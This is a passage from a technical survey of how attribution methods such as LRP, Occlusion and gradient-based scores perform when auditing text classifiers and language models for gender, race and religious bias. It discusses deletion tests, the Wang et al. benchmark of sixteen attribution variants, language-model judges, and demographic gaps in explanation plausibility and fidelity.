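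These models all classify images, so the results may not hold for text. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data even for images. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed on tasks designed so that one of several objects determined the label. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues randomised a BERT sentiment classifier layer by layer. Integrated Gradients had kept the outlines of images, but on text its scores became unrelated to the original ones, with a median similarity close to zero. They attribute this partly to summing the scores over each token's embedding, where positive and negative values cancel. LRP also sums scores this way, but they did not test it.

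Relevance scores can mislead a gender audit if the propagation rule gives "she" high relevance for every occupation. The auditor would then report that "nurse" predictions rely on gender, when the score shows only that the pronoun produces strong activations. An easy check is to compute relevance for a second occupation and see whether "she" still scores high. In a two-class model, where the logits are often close to negatives of each other, randomising the final layer and checking whether the heat maps stay almost identical is more informative.

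### Deletion tests and unnatural text

Leave-one-out and deletion curves both rely on text with words removed, but fine-tuning data consist mostly of complete sentences. If the "nurse" score falls for "graduated from Lehigh and worked", the model may have lost evidence, or it may be handling an unusual input badly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that divide an output among inputs, describes this as requiring a method to extrapolate.

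Researchers on both sides of the LRP debates concede the problem. You et al. list it among their limitations, and Achtibat et al. acknowledge that the result also depends on what replaces the removed tokens. Binder et al. make the same two points about images, but still prefer damaging the input to randomising the model, because the test at least concerns the model people will use.

Achtibat and colleagues address this by measuring the area between the two deletion curves. At each step, the texts behind both curves are missing the same number of tokens, so subtracting one curve from the other removes any general decline caused by the damage. This works only if both deletion orders do equal damage, but removing "the" and "of" from a biography leaves something like a headline, while removing the nouns leaves nothing that resembles a biography.

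Sixt and colleagues describe another test, ROAR, which removes the highest-scoring features from the training data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. The gaps are familiar to the new model because it was trained with them, but it is a different model from the original. If every "she" were removed, it might learn to use "husband" instead. ROAR would then show that the pronoun was replaceable, but not whether the original classifier had relied on it.

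Gender words, unlike most words, have natural substitutes, so an auditor can replace them instead of deleting them. Suppose a biography has a "nurse" logit of 2.0 with "she", 1.4 with the pronoun deleted, 1.9 with "they" and 1.0 with "he". Deleting "she" lowers the logit by 0.6, but most of that drop may come from damage to the sentence, since the grammatical, gender-neutral version with "they" lowers it by only 0.1. Changing "she" to "he" lowers it by 1.0. These results all come from the same model, so the claim that it "relies on gender" means little unless the auditor states whether the pronoun was deleted or what replaced it.

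### Words that matter only together

A relevance score belongs to one word, but a model can respond to a combination. Consider two toxicity classifiers and a comment that contains both "not" and the name of a religious group:

| Words present | Logit of classifier A | Logit of classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "not" only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Group term only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |

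Classifier A adds 0.5 to a comment's toxicity score for each of two words, one of which names a group, while classifier B multiplies the two inputs. When a comment contains both words, AttnLRP and Shapley values both assign 0.5 to each word in either classifier. But A raises the toxicity score of every comment that names the group, including harmless ones, whereas B raises it only when the other word is also present. The same reliance score would therefore describe a classifier that penalises any mention of Muslims and one that does so only in a particular construction.

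The standard measure of a pairwise interaction separates them:

I = f(both) − f("not" only) − f(group term only) + f(neither)

The output with both tokens, minus the outputs with only one of them, plus the output with neither, is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for A and 1.0 for B. The drawback is the number of pairs. A text with 72 tokens has 2,556, although an auditor who cares about one group term needs only the 71 that contain it. The "only" and "neither" versions are also made by deleting tokens, which damages the text, so the uncertainty about deletion applies here too.

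LRP scores change with context, as the changing sign of "n't" in the film reviews showed. By comparing a group term's relevance across many comments, an auditor could notice that it is high only near "not", which a single heat map cannot show. Some extensions score pairs of features directly. You and colleagues mention one, BiLRP, for models that measure the similarity of two inputs. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that models with correlated inputs need scores for groups of features.

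### A theorem about additive attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear attributions can fail to do better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. The results hold for "moderately rich" classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. They cover describing a model's behaviour near an input, identifying spurious features, and telling people what to change to get a different decision.

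An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and for a baseline. It is linear if the attribution for the sum of two models equals the sum of their attributions. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Relevance scores can be uninformative even for a function with one input. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x². Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with zero as the baseline, any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both functions at x = 1. But a small increase in x from that point raises f and lowers g, so a user can't tell from the score which way the output will move.

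LRP only partly meets the theorem's conditions. It is complete, for a baseline output of zero, only when it conserves relevance, and biases, stabilisers and AttnLRP's softmax rule can prevent this. LRP is linear when an auditor adds or subtracts the logits of one network, and also when two networks run side by side and a final step adds their outputs. But the theorem defines linearity over functions, and LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, so the theorem does not automatically apply to LRP.

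LRP falls outside the theorem's conditions because it loses relevance and depends on implementation, but neither property makes it more informative. The theorem shows only that methods meeting its conditions can fail, not that they fail on every model. On SST, CP-LRP's correlation with leave-one-out is 0.52, well above chance.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which can outperform more complex attribution methods. Whether the model relies on gender is too vague a question for this approach. A concrete version is whether the predicted occupation would change if every "she" and "her" became "he" and "his", which takes one extra forward pass per biography to answer.

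## Using token scores to find biased predictions and compare models

Ali and colleagues used LRP to look for bias in a film review classifier without swapping or removing any words. The classifier was a public version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, already fine-tuned on SST-2. They computed CP-LRP scores for the names of people in the reviews, starting from the positive logit minus the negative logit, so a name with positive relevance pushed the prediction towards "positive".

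### What the audit of names found

Ali and colleagues found no consistent gender bias because relevance was distributed similarly for male and female names, although the reviews mention more men. The Western male names at the positive end of their ranking included "coen", "lee" and "barry", and the negative end included "saddam hussein", "chan" and "castro". The highest-ranked woman was "sally jesse raphael", and they attributed her high position to her "typically male family name".

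The gender result uses all the names, but the contrast between Western and non-Western names comes from a few entries at the two ends of a ranking. "Lee" is also a common Chinese and Korean surname, and in a film review it could mean the Taiwanese director Ang Lee. "Coen" probably means the Coen brothers. The model may therefore have learned the reputations of particular film-makers. The average score for each group of names, excluding celebrities, would be better evidence of bias.

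Ali and colleagues preferred real reviews to templates such as "<name> is a successful <job_title>" because templates may not resemble the training data, which can make predictions unstable. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) partly supports this choice. On four language tasks, small changes that kept a template's meaning similar produced very different bias measurements, some in opposite directions.

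They also argue that LRP is less prone to confounding than a count of how often each name appears in positive predictions. If a review calls a Jackie Chan film dull, the negative prediction would count against "chan", whereas LRP assigns part of the relevance to "dull". This doesn't fully separate the name from the words around it, because a word's relevance depends on its context, as the changing sign of "n't" showed. A name that appears mostly in negative reviews could therefore score lower than it would elsewhere.

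Ali and colleagues did not make the obvious check of replacing "chan" with "lee" in the same review to see whether the prediction changed. They present the lack of counterfactual examples as an advantage. But the same model's predictions can change greatly when one word is swapped. According to its model card, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY" gets a positive probability of 0.89 for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan. The odds differ by a factor of 93.

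The same objection applies to that sentence, which is also a template. It expresses no opinion, so a classifier with only two labels has little besides the country to base its prediction on. The effect could be much smaller in a review that calls the film a masterpiece.

### Swapping names in real sentences

An auditor can swap names in real sentences instead of artificial templates. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. On average, a comment's toxicity score differed by 0.10 to 0.12 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between the highest- and lowest-scoring names, and its sentiment score differed by 0.36 to 0.42 (on a scale from −1 to 1). Toxicity scores tended to change less when the original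 comment was more toxic (a correlation of −0.48), which is consistent with the suspicion that neutral templates exaggerate the effect of a name. Ali and colleagues list this study as template-based, although its sentences came from real comments.

Some names should change the score. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that comparing a man to Hitler means something different from comparing him to Gandhi. Likewise, the negative relevance of "saddam hussein" may not be an error.

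Common names avoid much of this problem. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) used software to find the people named in 8,891 English tweets and replaced them with common names from different countries, making 50 versions of each tweet per country. They then ran popular classifiers for sentiment, emotion, hate speech and offensive language on the tweets. Moroccan names raised the number of "anger" predictions by 60.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for British names. The order reversed for hate speech, where British names raised the number of "hate" predictions by 23.5 per cent and Moroccan names by 2.0 per cent. The hate speech figures probably involve few tweets, because "non-hate" predictions fell by only 0.2 per cent with British names, so the classifier must have labelled roughly one tweet in a hundred as hateful.

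Swapping names in real sentences also distorts the text a little. In Barriere and Cifuentes's results, names from all 15 countries, including Britain and the United States, raised the number of negative predictions by 3.4 to 7.9 per cent. They think this happened because the altered tweets were slightly unlike real ones. Comparing two countries' names is therefore safer than comparing either with the original tweet. An LRP audit could use relevance scores to pick out suspicious names, then test them with swaps in the reviews where they appeared.

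### How researchers had used explanations for fairness

Ali and colleagues scored names across a whole dataset, which was unusual at the time. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-processing papers, for work that cited common explanation methods and mentioned fairness or bias. They found only a handful of papers that used explanations to investigate social bias, and all but one of those did so on a few illustrative examples. Including work they knew from elsewhere, they list seven studies, nearly all about hate speech. None used LRP, but they did not search for citations of LRP, so they could easily have missed papers that used it.

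Balkır and colleagues give several reasons why explanations had contributed so little:

- Most methods explain one prediction at a time. The auditor has to choose which predictions to examine, and so must already suspect a particular bias.
- It is hard to tell how far a finding from one text applies to others.
- People may not recognise a bias when they see it. If a classifier flags a slur that a community has reclaimed, the explanation may look reasonable to someone who doesn't know about that usage.
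- Developers can manipulate a model so that its explanations hide its reliance on protected attributes, a practice known as fairwashing.
- Most fairness measures concern outcomes, while explanations concern the process that led to them.

Researchers lack a precise definition of a fair process, so they usually check whether the model uses words such as gendered pronouns. Balkır and colleagues suspect that this encourages "colourblind" models, which ignore explicit group terms but may still treat groups unequally. Measuring a model's reliance on sensitive tokens has the same limitation.

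They also question the common view that biased associations are accidents of a dataset, which a more robust model would avoid. The association between gender and occupation exists outside the data, so a model could learn it even from a representative sample. Someone has to decide that the model should not use this association, because that cannot be determined from attributions.

### A test of sixteen attribution variants

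Wang and colleagues used a large quantitative test instead of illustrative examples. They first released their study in September 2025, then revised it and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They used comments from two datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, to study three types of bias: race (Black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish).

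They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the comments and prompted three language models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) to say yes or no to whether a comment was toxic. To test whether the results held for debiased models, they added six alternative training methods for BERT and RoBERTa and three alternative prompts for the language models.

The sixteen attribution variants come from eleven methods. Four of the methods, including Gradient×Input, score every embedding dimension, and each appears twice because Wang and colleagues combined those scores using either the mean or the L2 norm. Occlusion (leave-one-out) also appears twice, with and without the sign of its scores.

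For every comment, they computed sensitive-token reliance and individual unfairness. They then correlated the two across comments, separately for each combination of predicted class c and group g, and averaged the absolute values:

fairness correlation = average over c and g of |corr(reliance(x, c), IU(x))|

Here IU(x) is the individual unfairness of comment x. A value near 1 would mean that reliance has an almost perfect linear relationship with whether a swap would change the prediction. Because the measure uses absolute values, a useless method scores slightly above zero. For a test set of 4,000 comments split evenly among two classes and two groups, chance would give about 0.025.

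These figures are for race in Civil Comments, before any debiasing. The last column gives comprehensiveness (the deletion measure of faithfulness) in percentage points.

| Attribution | Fairness correlation, BERT | Fairness correlation, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion, signed | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 |
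| Attention Rollout | 0.59 | 0.02 | 4.37 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.81 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 |
| DeepLift, L2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 4.72 |
| Gradient×Input, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.89 |
| Attention Flow | 0.47 | 0.04 | 4.01 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.68 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | – | 16.08 |
| Gradient×Input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7.44 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 |
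| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| DeepLift, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.68 |
| Progressive Inference | – | 0.025 | – |

Occlusion and the L2-based scores worked on both BERT and Qwen3-4B. Attention weights did as well as signed Occlusion on BERT but much worse on Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues found similar patterns on Jigsaw, in sentiment classification of tweets about men and women, and with two other language models that had not been trained towards human values. Correlations were low mainly for models that had little individual unfairness to detect.

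Even the best correlation on Qwen3-4B, 0.32, corresponds to only about a tenth of the variation in individual unfairness. Occlusion also has an advantage in this test, because masking a group term is similar to replacing it. An auditor who has a list of group terms and their substitutes can measure individual unfairness directly. With two groups, this takes one extra forward pass per comment, which is less computation than a gradient needs. Attributions are more useful when a word has no clean substitute or the auditor doesn't yet know which words to swap.

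### How confidence may inflate the correlations

Some of the correlation may reflect how confident the model is, whatever its reliance on group terms. If p is the probability of the predicted class and z its log-odds, then:

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂x

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but about 0.02 when p is 0.98. A confident prediction therefore has small gradients at every word, and its probability also changes little after most swaps. As a result, the gradient score of a group term would correlate with individual unfairness even if the term were no more important than its neighbours.

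Wang and colleagues define the classifier's output as a probability, so the problem arises if their attributions explain that output rather than the logit. One of their results is consistent with the problem. When they split 4,000 Qwen3-4B predictions into halves by gradient L2 score, average individual unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower. Ranking the predictions by confidence alone would be a simple control, but none of the sixteen variants does this.

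### Why the L2 norm did better than the mean

Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of mean-based scores to their dependence on the correct direction of each contribution. Individual unfairness counts a swap equally whether it raises or lowers the probability. However, signed Occlusion also depends on direction, and it did almost as well as the absolute version.

Another possible reason is that Gradient×Input looks at the wrong change. Swapping a group term moves its embedding from x to x′. For a small move, the score changes by approximately:

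f(x′) − f(x) ≈ Σₖ (x′ₖ − xₖ) · ∂f/∂xₖ

where k runs over the embedding dimensions. Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient by xₖ itself, which approximates the effect of moving the embedding to zero. Suppose f = 3x₁ − 3x₂ and the group term has the embedding (1, 1). The two products are 3 and −3, so their mean is zero. If the substitute has the embedding (1, −1), the swap nevertheless raises the score from 0 to 6. The L2 norm of the products is 4.2, which does warn the auditor that the score is sensitive to this token, although it gives neither the direction nor the size of the change.

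Methods that did better on deletion tests were not always better at detecting bias. On BERT, mean-based Gradient×Input had higher comprehensiveness than the L2 version, 7.44 against 4.89, but a lower fairness correlation. Removing the sign from Occlusion's scores reduced its comprehensiveness from 13.16 to 0.79, because the ranking then mixed words that supported the class with words that opposed it. Its fairness correlation, however, rose slightly. Wang and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness involves removing words of any kind from a text, whereas their detection test involves replacing only group terms. They advise against choosing a method for bias detection by its faithfulness scores.

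### What the results suggest about LRP

LRP was not among the sixteen variants, so its ability to detect biased predictions has to be inferred from similar methods. CP-LRP, as Ali and colleagues implement it, is Gradient×Input summed over a token's embedding, with some factors held constant. Mean-based Gradient×Input has the same form, except that it divides the sum by the number of embedding dimensions. This number is the same for every token, so the division doesn't affect correlations, and the two methods otherwise differ only in their gradients. LRP may therefore share a weakness of mean-based scores, which is that large positive and negative contributions from a group term can cancel.

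The study's results for the methods most similar to LRP are inconclusive. DecompX splits the model's internal vectors into one part per input token and carries these parts forward to the class score. Like LRP, it gives each token a signed share of the output. It had the highest comprehensiveness on BERT, but its fairness correlation of 0.40 was below that of every L2-based method. DeepLift passes differences from a reference input back through the network, and its mean-based version had a fairness correlation of only 0.06. Wang and colleagues used the implementation in Captum, a general-purpose library, so the low correlation may be due more to missing rules for transformers than to backward propagation.

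LRP may also work better than plain Gradient×Input, because its rule for layer normalisation prevents the loss of relevance that affects ordinary gradients, and it did better in the deletion tests on small transformers. Mean-based Integrated Gradients, another signed method, reached 0.45 on BERT. Researchers could run CP-LRP and AttnLRP on the same comments and compare the signed sum with its absolute value, to test whether the sign was the problem, and with the L2 norm, to test whether cancellation was.

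### Choosing the fairest of several models

A company with several candidate classifiers might want to pick the one that relies least on group terms. Wang and colleagues simulated this choice with seven versions each of BERT and RoBERTa and four versions of each language model. They calculated each version's average absolute reliance on group terms across a validation set of 200 or 500 comments, ranked the versions by this average, and compared the ranking with average individual unfairness on the test set. As a baseline, they also ranked the versions by individual unfairness on the same validation set.

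Average individual unfairness varied a lot between versions, from 0.50 to 4.43 percentage points for BERT on race in Civil Comments. Some attributions occasionally ranked the versions well, such as gradient L2 for race and religion on BERT, but none consistently matched the baseline. The baseline ranked the language model versions perfectly, but there were only four to rank, which makes this less impressive. The baseline was also consistently better than the attributions at placing the fairest version at or near the top.

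Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes how a model's attributions behave, so scores are comparable within one model but not between models. Scores can also differ in scale between models. BERT normalises its embeddings before the first layer, so doubling all of them would leave the predictions almost unchanged but halve the gradients with respect to the embeddings. The gradient norm would then make the model with doubled embeddings look half as reliant on group terms as the original, even though the two are almost identical. Gradient×Input avoids this problem because the larger input offsets the smaller gradient.

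Wang and colleagues recommend against using attributions to select models, since attributions often take more computation than the swaps. They had better results using attributions to reduce bias during training. Direct measurement also has limits, because neither reliance nor group differences in accuracy or error rates on the validation set predicted those differences on the test set better than chance.

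### People who look at the explanations

An auditor can also judge each prediction by reading its explanations instead of using a formula. Wang and colleagues tested this with 48 comments about race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. Participants read a comment and decided whether it was toxic. They then saw three explanations of the model's prediction, either all with signs or all without. They rated from 1 to 5 how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias and how easy each explanation was to interpret.

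| Explanation | Signed | Correlation of bias ratings with individual unfairness | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute | No | 0.433 | 2.920 |
| Attention weights | No | 0.402 | 2.256 |
| Occlusion, signed | Yes | 0.342 | 2.780 |
| KernelSHAP | Yes | 0.254 | 2.518 |
| Gradient×Input, L2 | No | 0.123 | 3.179 |
| Gradient×Input, mean | Yes | −0.078 | 2.439 |

Participants found the L2 version of Gradient×Input easiest to interpret, but it barely helped them identify unfair predictions. The mean-based version, which most resembles an LRP heat map, didn't help at all. Four of the six annotators said that explanations without signs were more helpful.

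The sample is too small to rank the methods confidently. With 48 independent observations, a correlation of 0.433 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.64, which includes the results for signed Occlusion and KernelSHAP. The study also didn't include ratings made without an explanation. People may be able to guess from the comment alone that a model would react to the racial terms in it, so part of the 0.433 correlation may not be due to the explanation.

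### Language models as judges

Wang and colleagues also asked two language models, Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's larger open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, to find biased predictions among 4,000 that Qwen3-4B had made on comments about race. In one test, they asked each model whether stereotypes or racial bias had influenced the prediction. In the other, they asked for the five words that had mattered most and counted the prediction as biased if the list contained a group term. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with the highest gradient L2 scores.

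| Method | Predictions flagged | Average individual unfairness, flagged | Average individual unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient L2, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B rarely labeled predictions as biased, and the 86 it did flag were much fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better when asked directly, but the predictions it judged unbiased still had an average individual unfairness of 2.35 points. Both models did slightly worse when asked for ten words instead of five. The gradient score separated the two groups far more clearly, though confidence may have affected this result too.

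Both judges date from 2025, and much stronger models are now available, so these results don't show how well a current model would do. The direct question is also a poor match for the measurement, because individual unfairness depends on what the classifier would have predicted if the comment had mentioned a different group. A judge cannot observe that from one comment and one answer, but it could if it were able to run the classifier on swapped comments.

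### Why the study left out reasoning models

Wang and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, and did not prompt the other models to reason step by step. They had found that attributions for the final answer fell mainly on the intermediate steps rather than on the comment. For example, if a model writes "this insults a religious group" and then answers "yes", the word "insults" may get most of the attribution, even if the model wrote it only because the comment mentioned Muslims.

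LRP would face the same obstacle. The generated words become inputs to the next step, so relevance that reaches them stops there. To trace it back to the comment, an auditor would have to run a separate backward pass to explain why the model generated each word, then combine the results. Swapping is still straightforward, because the auditor only has to change the group term, rerun the model's reasoning from the beginning and compare the answers. If the model samples its words at random, this takes several runs per comment, because the answer may change even when the comment does not.

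## How well explanations serve different demographic groups

An explanation can serve one group worse than another in two ways. The words it highlights may make less sense to readers from that group (a plausibility gap), or it may describe the model less accurately when a text is about that group (a faithfulness gap). Researchers have measured the plausibility gap with LRP, but the main studies of the faithfulness gap used other methods.

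### Whose marked words the model matches

Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, recruited 929 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They excluded some, mostly because their reported ethnicity did not match their Prolific profile. The remaining 744 formed six groups of 124: Black, Latino and white annotators, each split into a younger group (below 36) and an older one (above 37). Each person chose a label for about ten texts and marked the words that supported it. Annotators for most earlier rationale datasets were given the correct label instead of choosing one.

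The texts came from two sentiment datasets, DynaSent (customer reviews) and SST-2, and from CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense. One person from each group annotated each text. People who choose different labels will mark different words, so Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales only where all six annotators had chosen the same label. That left 209 of 480 texts in DynaSent, 152 of 263 in SST-2 and 161 of 500 in CoS-E, so the results describe only the clearer 42 per cent of the material.

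Jakobsen and colleagues fine-tuned 16 transformers on each dataset and explained the predictions with CP-LRP and Attention Rollout. Both methods score every word, whereas a person either marks a word or doesn't. To make the two comparable, they calculated the average share of words that each group marked in each dataset, then selected that share of the words in each text, taking those the model scored highest. If a group marked 30 per cent of the words on average, the model's rationale for a 20-word sentence is the six words with the highest scores.

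Token-F1 measures the overlap. Precision P is the share of the model's words that the person also marked, and recall R is the share of the person's words that the model also selected:

token-F1 = average over texts of 2PR / (P + R)

If the annotator marked four words and three of them are among the model's six, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.75 and token-F1 is 0.60.

With LRP, token-F1 averaged .29 over the 16 models, and the average gap between a model's best- and worst-matched groups was .054. On both sentiment datasets, the models' rationales matched those of older annotators better than those of younger ones within each ethnic group, except among white annotators on SST-2, where they matched the younger group better. Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that the informal film reviews in SST-2 suit younger readers. Group differences on CoS-E were small. Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that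 models align best with annotators who are older, white or both.

### How much of the pattern comes from longer rationales

Token-F1 rises when people mark more words, even if the model's choices are random. If a group marks 30 per cent of the words and the model picks 30 per cent at random, precision and recall are both about 0.30, and so is token-F1. The expected score by chance is therefore roughly the share of words that the group marks. Jakobsen and colleagues report these shares in an appendix:

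| Share of words marked (%) | Black, older | Black, younger | Latino, older | Latino, younger | White, older | White, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 33.7 | 32.5 | 31.5 | 29.8 | 34.7 | 29.1 |
| SST-2 | 32.1 | 25.1 | 30.7 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 32.7 |
| CoS-E | 31.9 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 32.2 | 33.3 | 33.6 |

On the sentiment datasets, older annotators marked more words than younger ones in every ethnic group except white annotators on SST-2. The agreement scores show the same pattern, including the exception. On CoS-E, neither the agreement scores nor the shares of words marked differed much. Random word choices would produce gaps of about .056, .076 and .022 on the three datasets, an average of .051, compared with an observed gap of .054.

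The age pattern may not be an artefact, since the models' choices were not random. Jakobsen and colleagues report that in 24 per cent of cases, the words chosen by both model and person made up at least half of the words chosen by either. That overlap means a token-F1 of at least .67, so the remaining texts must average .17 or less for the overall average to be .29. LRP matched people well on about a quarter of the texts and poorly on the rest. But a group that marks more words still has an advantage, and subtracting each group's chance score would show how much of the gap remains.

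Attention Rollout produced similar group patterns, with more variation between models. Although the two methods are very different, their agreement is less reassuring than it would normally be, because both were evaluated against the same annotations with the same group-specific cut-offs. If the annotations caused the pattern, both methods would be expected to show it. For the same reason, the similar results from 16 models are not independent confirmations.

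### Cut-offs and disagreement among people

The cut-off also matters because, as Jakobsen and colleagues note, LRP scores are sparser than those of Attention Rollout, meaning that a few words get most of the relevance. If only two words in a 20-word sentence have high relevance, the cut-off still adds four more, whose order may be mostly noise. A stricter cut-off could change both the average agreement and the ranking of the groups. Jakobsen and colleagues acknowledge that overall agreement depends on how the scores are converted into a selection of words.

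People also differ in how they mark words. For the sentence "The art exhibit has a lot to offer", one reader might mark "a lot to offer" and another only "lot" and "offer", even though both call it positive for the same reason. Because each group had only one annotator per text, a difference between groups on any given text may reflect the individuals' habits rather than the groups'. Eberle and colleagues had three people mark each biography, which at least allows a comparison of individuals. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) models each annotator's explanations, using the annotator's identity as well as demographic data.

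Some groups' rationales may also be harder for anyone to match. Younger Black annotators agreed less with the other groups, especially on sentiment, while white annotators' rationales were on average more similar to everyone else's. A model that learned the most common way of judging reviews would therefore match younger Black annotators less well, even if it treated every text identically. Younger Black annotators also marked the fewest words on SST-2, which may have lowered these scores too.

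### Model size and distillation

Larger models generally predicted labels better, but their rationales did not match people's any better. With Attention Rollout, agreement fell significantly with model size on all three datasets. With LRP, it fell significantly only on DynaSent and rose significantly on CoS-E. A claim that larger models reason less like people would therefore depend on the attribution method. The gaps between groups were unrelated to model size.

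Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Jakobsen and colleagues found higher agreement for distilled models overall, but this rests mainly on one of the four:

| Distilled model | Token-F1 | Gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | .36 | .065 |
| MiniLM, 6 layers | .31 | .045 |
| DistilBERT | .29 | .064 |
| MiniLM, 12 layers | .27 | .045 |
| Average of all 16 models | .29 | .054 |

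Without DistilRoBERTa, the distilled models average .29, the same as the average for all 16 models. Two have smaller gaps than average and two have larger ones, so distillation shows no sign of making agreement more equal.

### Does lower agreement mean unfair treatment?

Jakobsen and colleagues argue that a model whose reasons for correct answers match those of only some groups will probably be less robust for the others. This would be a serious harm because test-set accuracy could conceal it. But they found that a model's agreement with a group's rationales did not correlate with its agreement with that group's labels. Testing the argument would require new texts that different groups label differently, to see whether the models perform worse for the groups whose rationales they matched poorly.

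Token-F1 measures only plausibility, so even a perfectly faithful explanation could score low if the model relies on words that no annotator marked. The annotators read the reviews but didn't write them and weren't described in them, so a low score for a group doesn't show that the classifier treated anyone in that group worse. The more direct harm would be to people who have to work with the explanations. A content moderator who finds the highlighted words unconvincing might overrule a correct prediction, and researchers could measure how often this happens in each group.

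*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) groups texts by the people they target instead of by annotator. It uses HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts with marked words, and measures disparity as the largest difference in average plausibility between any two targeted groups, such as women and refugees. It tests Integrated Gradients and SHAP, not LRP. Its main plausibility score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible cut-off, so there is no need to choose one. The score still depends on rationale length, because random scores get a higher area when annotators mark more words. If annotators mark longer passages in posts about one group, a gap can appear even when the explanations are equally good.

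### Unequal accuracy in tabular data

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations of models that predict from tables of data are equally accurate for different groups. They studied explanations in which a simple model is trained to imitate a complex one. Fidelity is how well the simple model reproduces the complex model's predictions, and a fidelity gap is a difference in fidelity between groups.

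One study tested LIME, SHAP and two kinds of simple model that imitate the original model across the whole dataset, using data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. The largest gap came from LIME's explanations of a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. The explanations reproduced the network's predictions with accuracy 21.4 percentage points lower for the worst-served racial group than on average. For a logistic regression on the same data, the gap was 2.0 points. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its scores then add up exactly to the prediction, but gaps appeared when it used fewer.

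SHAP's perfect result is a reason for caution about LRP. A method can satisfy conservation for every group, meaning that its word scores add up to the model's output, and still divide that total among the wrong words. Fidelity in this sense would not detect the error.

Balancing the groups in the data used to train decision-tree explanations did not reliably reduce the gaps between groups. A more robust way of training LIME reduced these gaps on three of the four datasets when the original model was a neural network, though some gaps remained.

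Balagopalan and colleagues simulated how fidelity gaps might affect the decisions of an admissions officer who relies on predictions and explanations. Larger gaps led to larger differences in decision accuracy between men and women. They estimate that more than 200 of about 60,000 applicants a year could get the wrong decision because of unfair explanations. They took the figures for human behaviour from user studies of a different task, so this estimate is only illustrative.

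### GECO and text that differs only in gender

Comparing explanations for men and women in ordinary text is difficult because the texts differ in many other ways. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with GECO, a dataset of 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books, each in a female, a male and a non-binary version. One variant of the dataset changes every gendered word, and a harder one changes only the words that refer to the grammatical subject. The classifier has to identify the gender, so only the changed words predict the label, and an attribution should highlight them.

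Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on the changed words, after the scores are scaled to be non-negative and add up to 1. If the four words of a sentence score 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.1, and the first two are the changed words, mass accuracy is 0.9. The measure is designed not to penalise an explanation for missing the second word, since the model may need only one of the two changed words.

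Wilming and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on BERT, but LRP was not one of them. Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LIME did best. On the harder sentences, most methods placed less than a quarter of the attribution on the changed words. Results also depended on which layers the researchers had trained, even among versions of BERT that classified over 98 per cent of the easier sentences correctly. Retraining or fine-tuning the embeddings helped most. Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT's embeddings contain gender bias that distorts the explanations.

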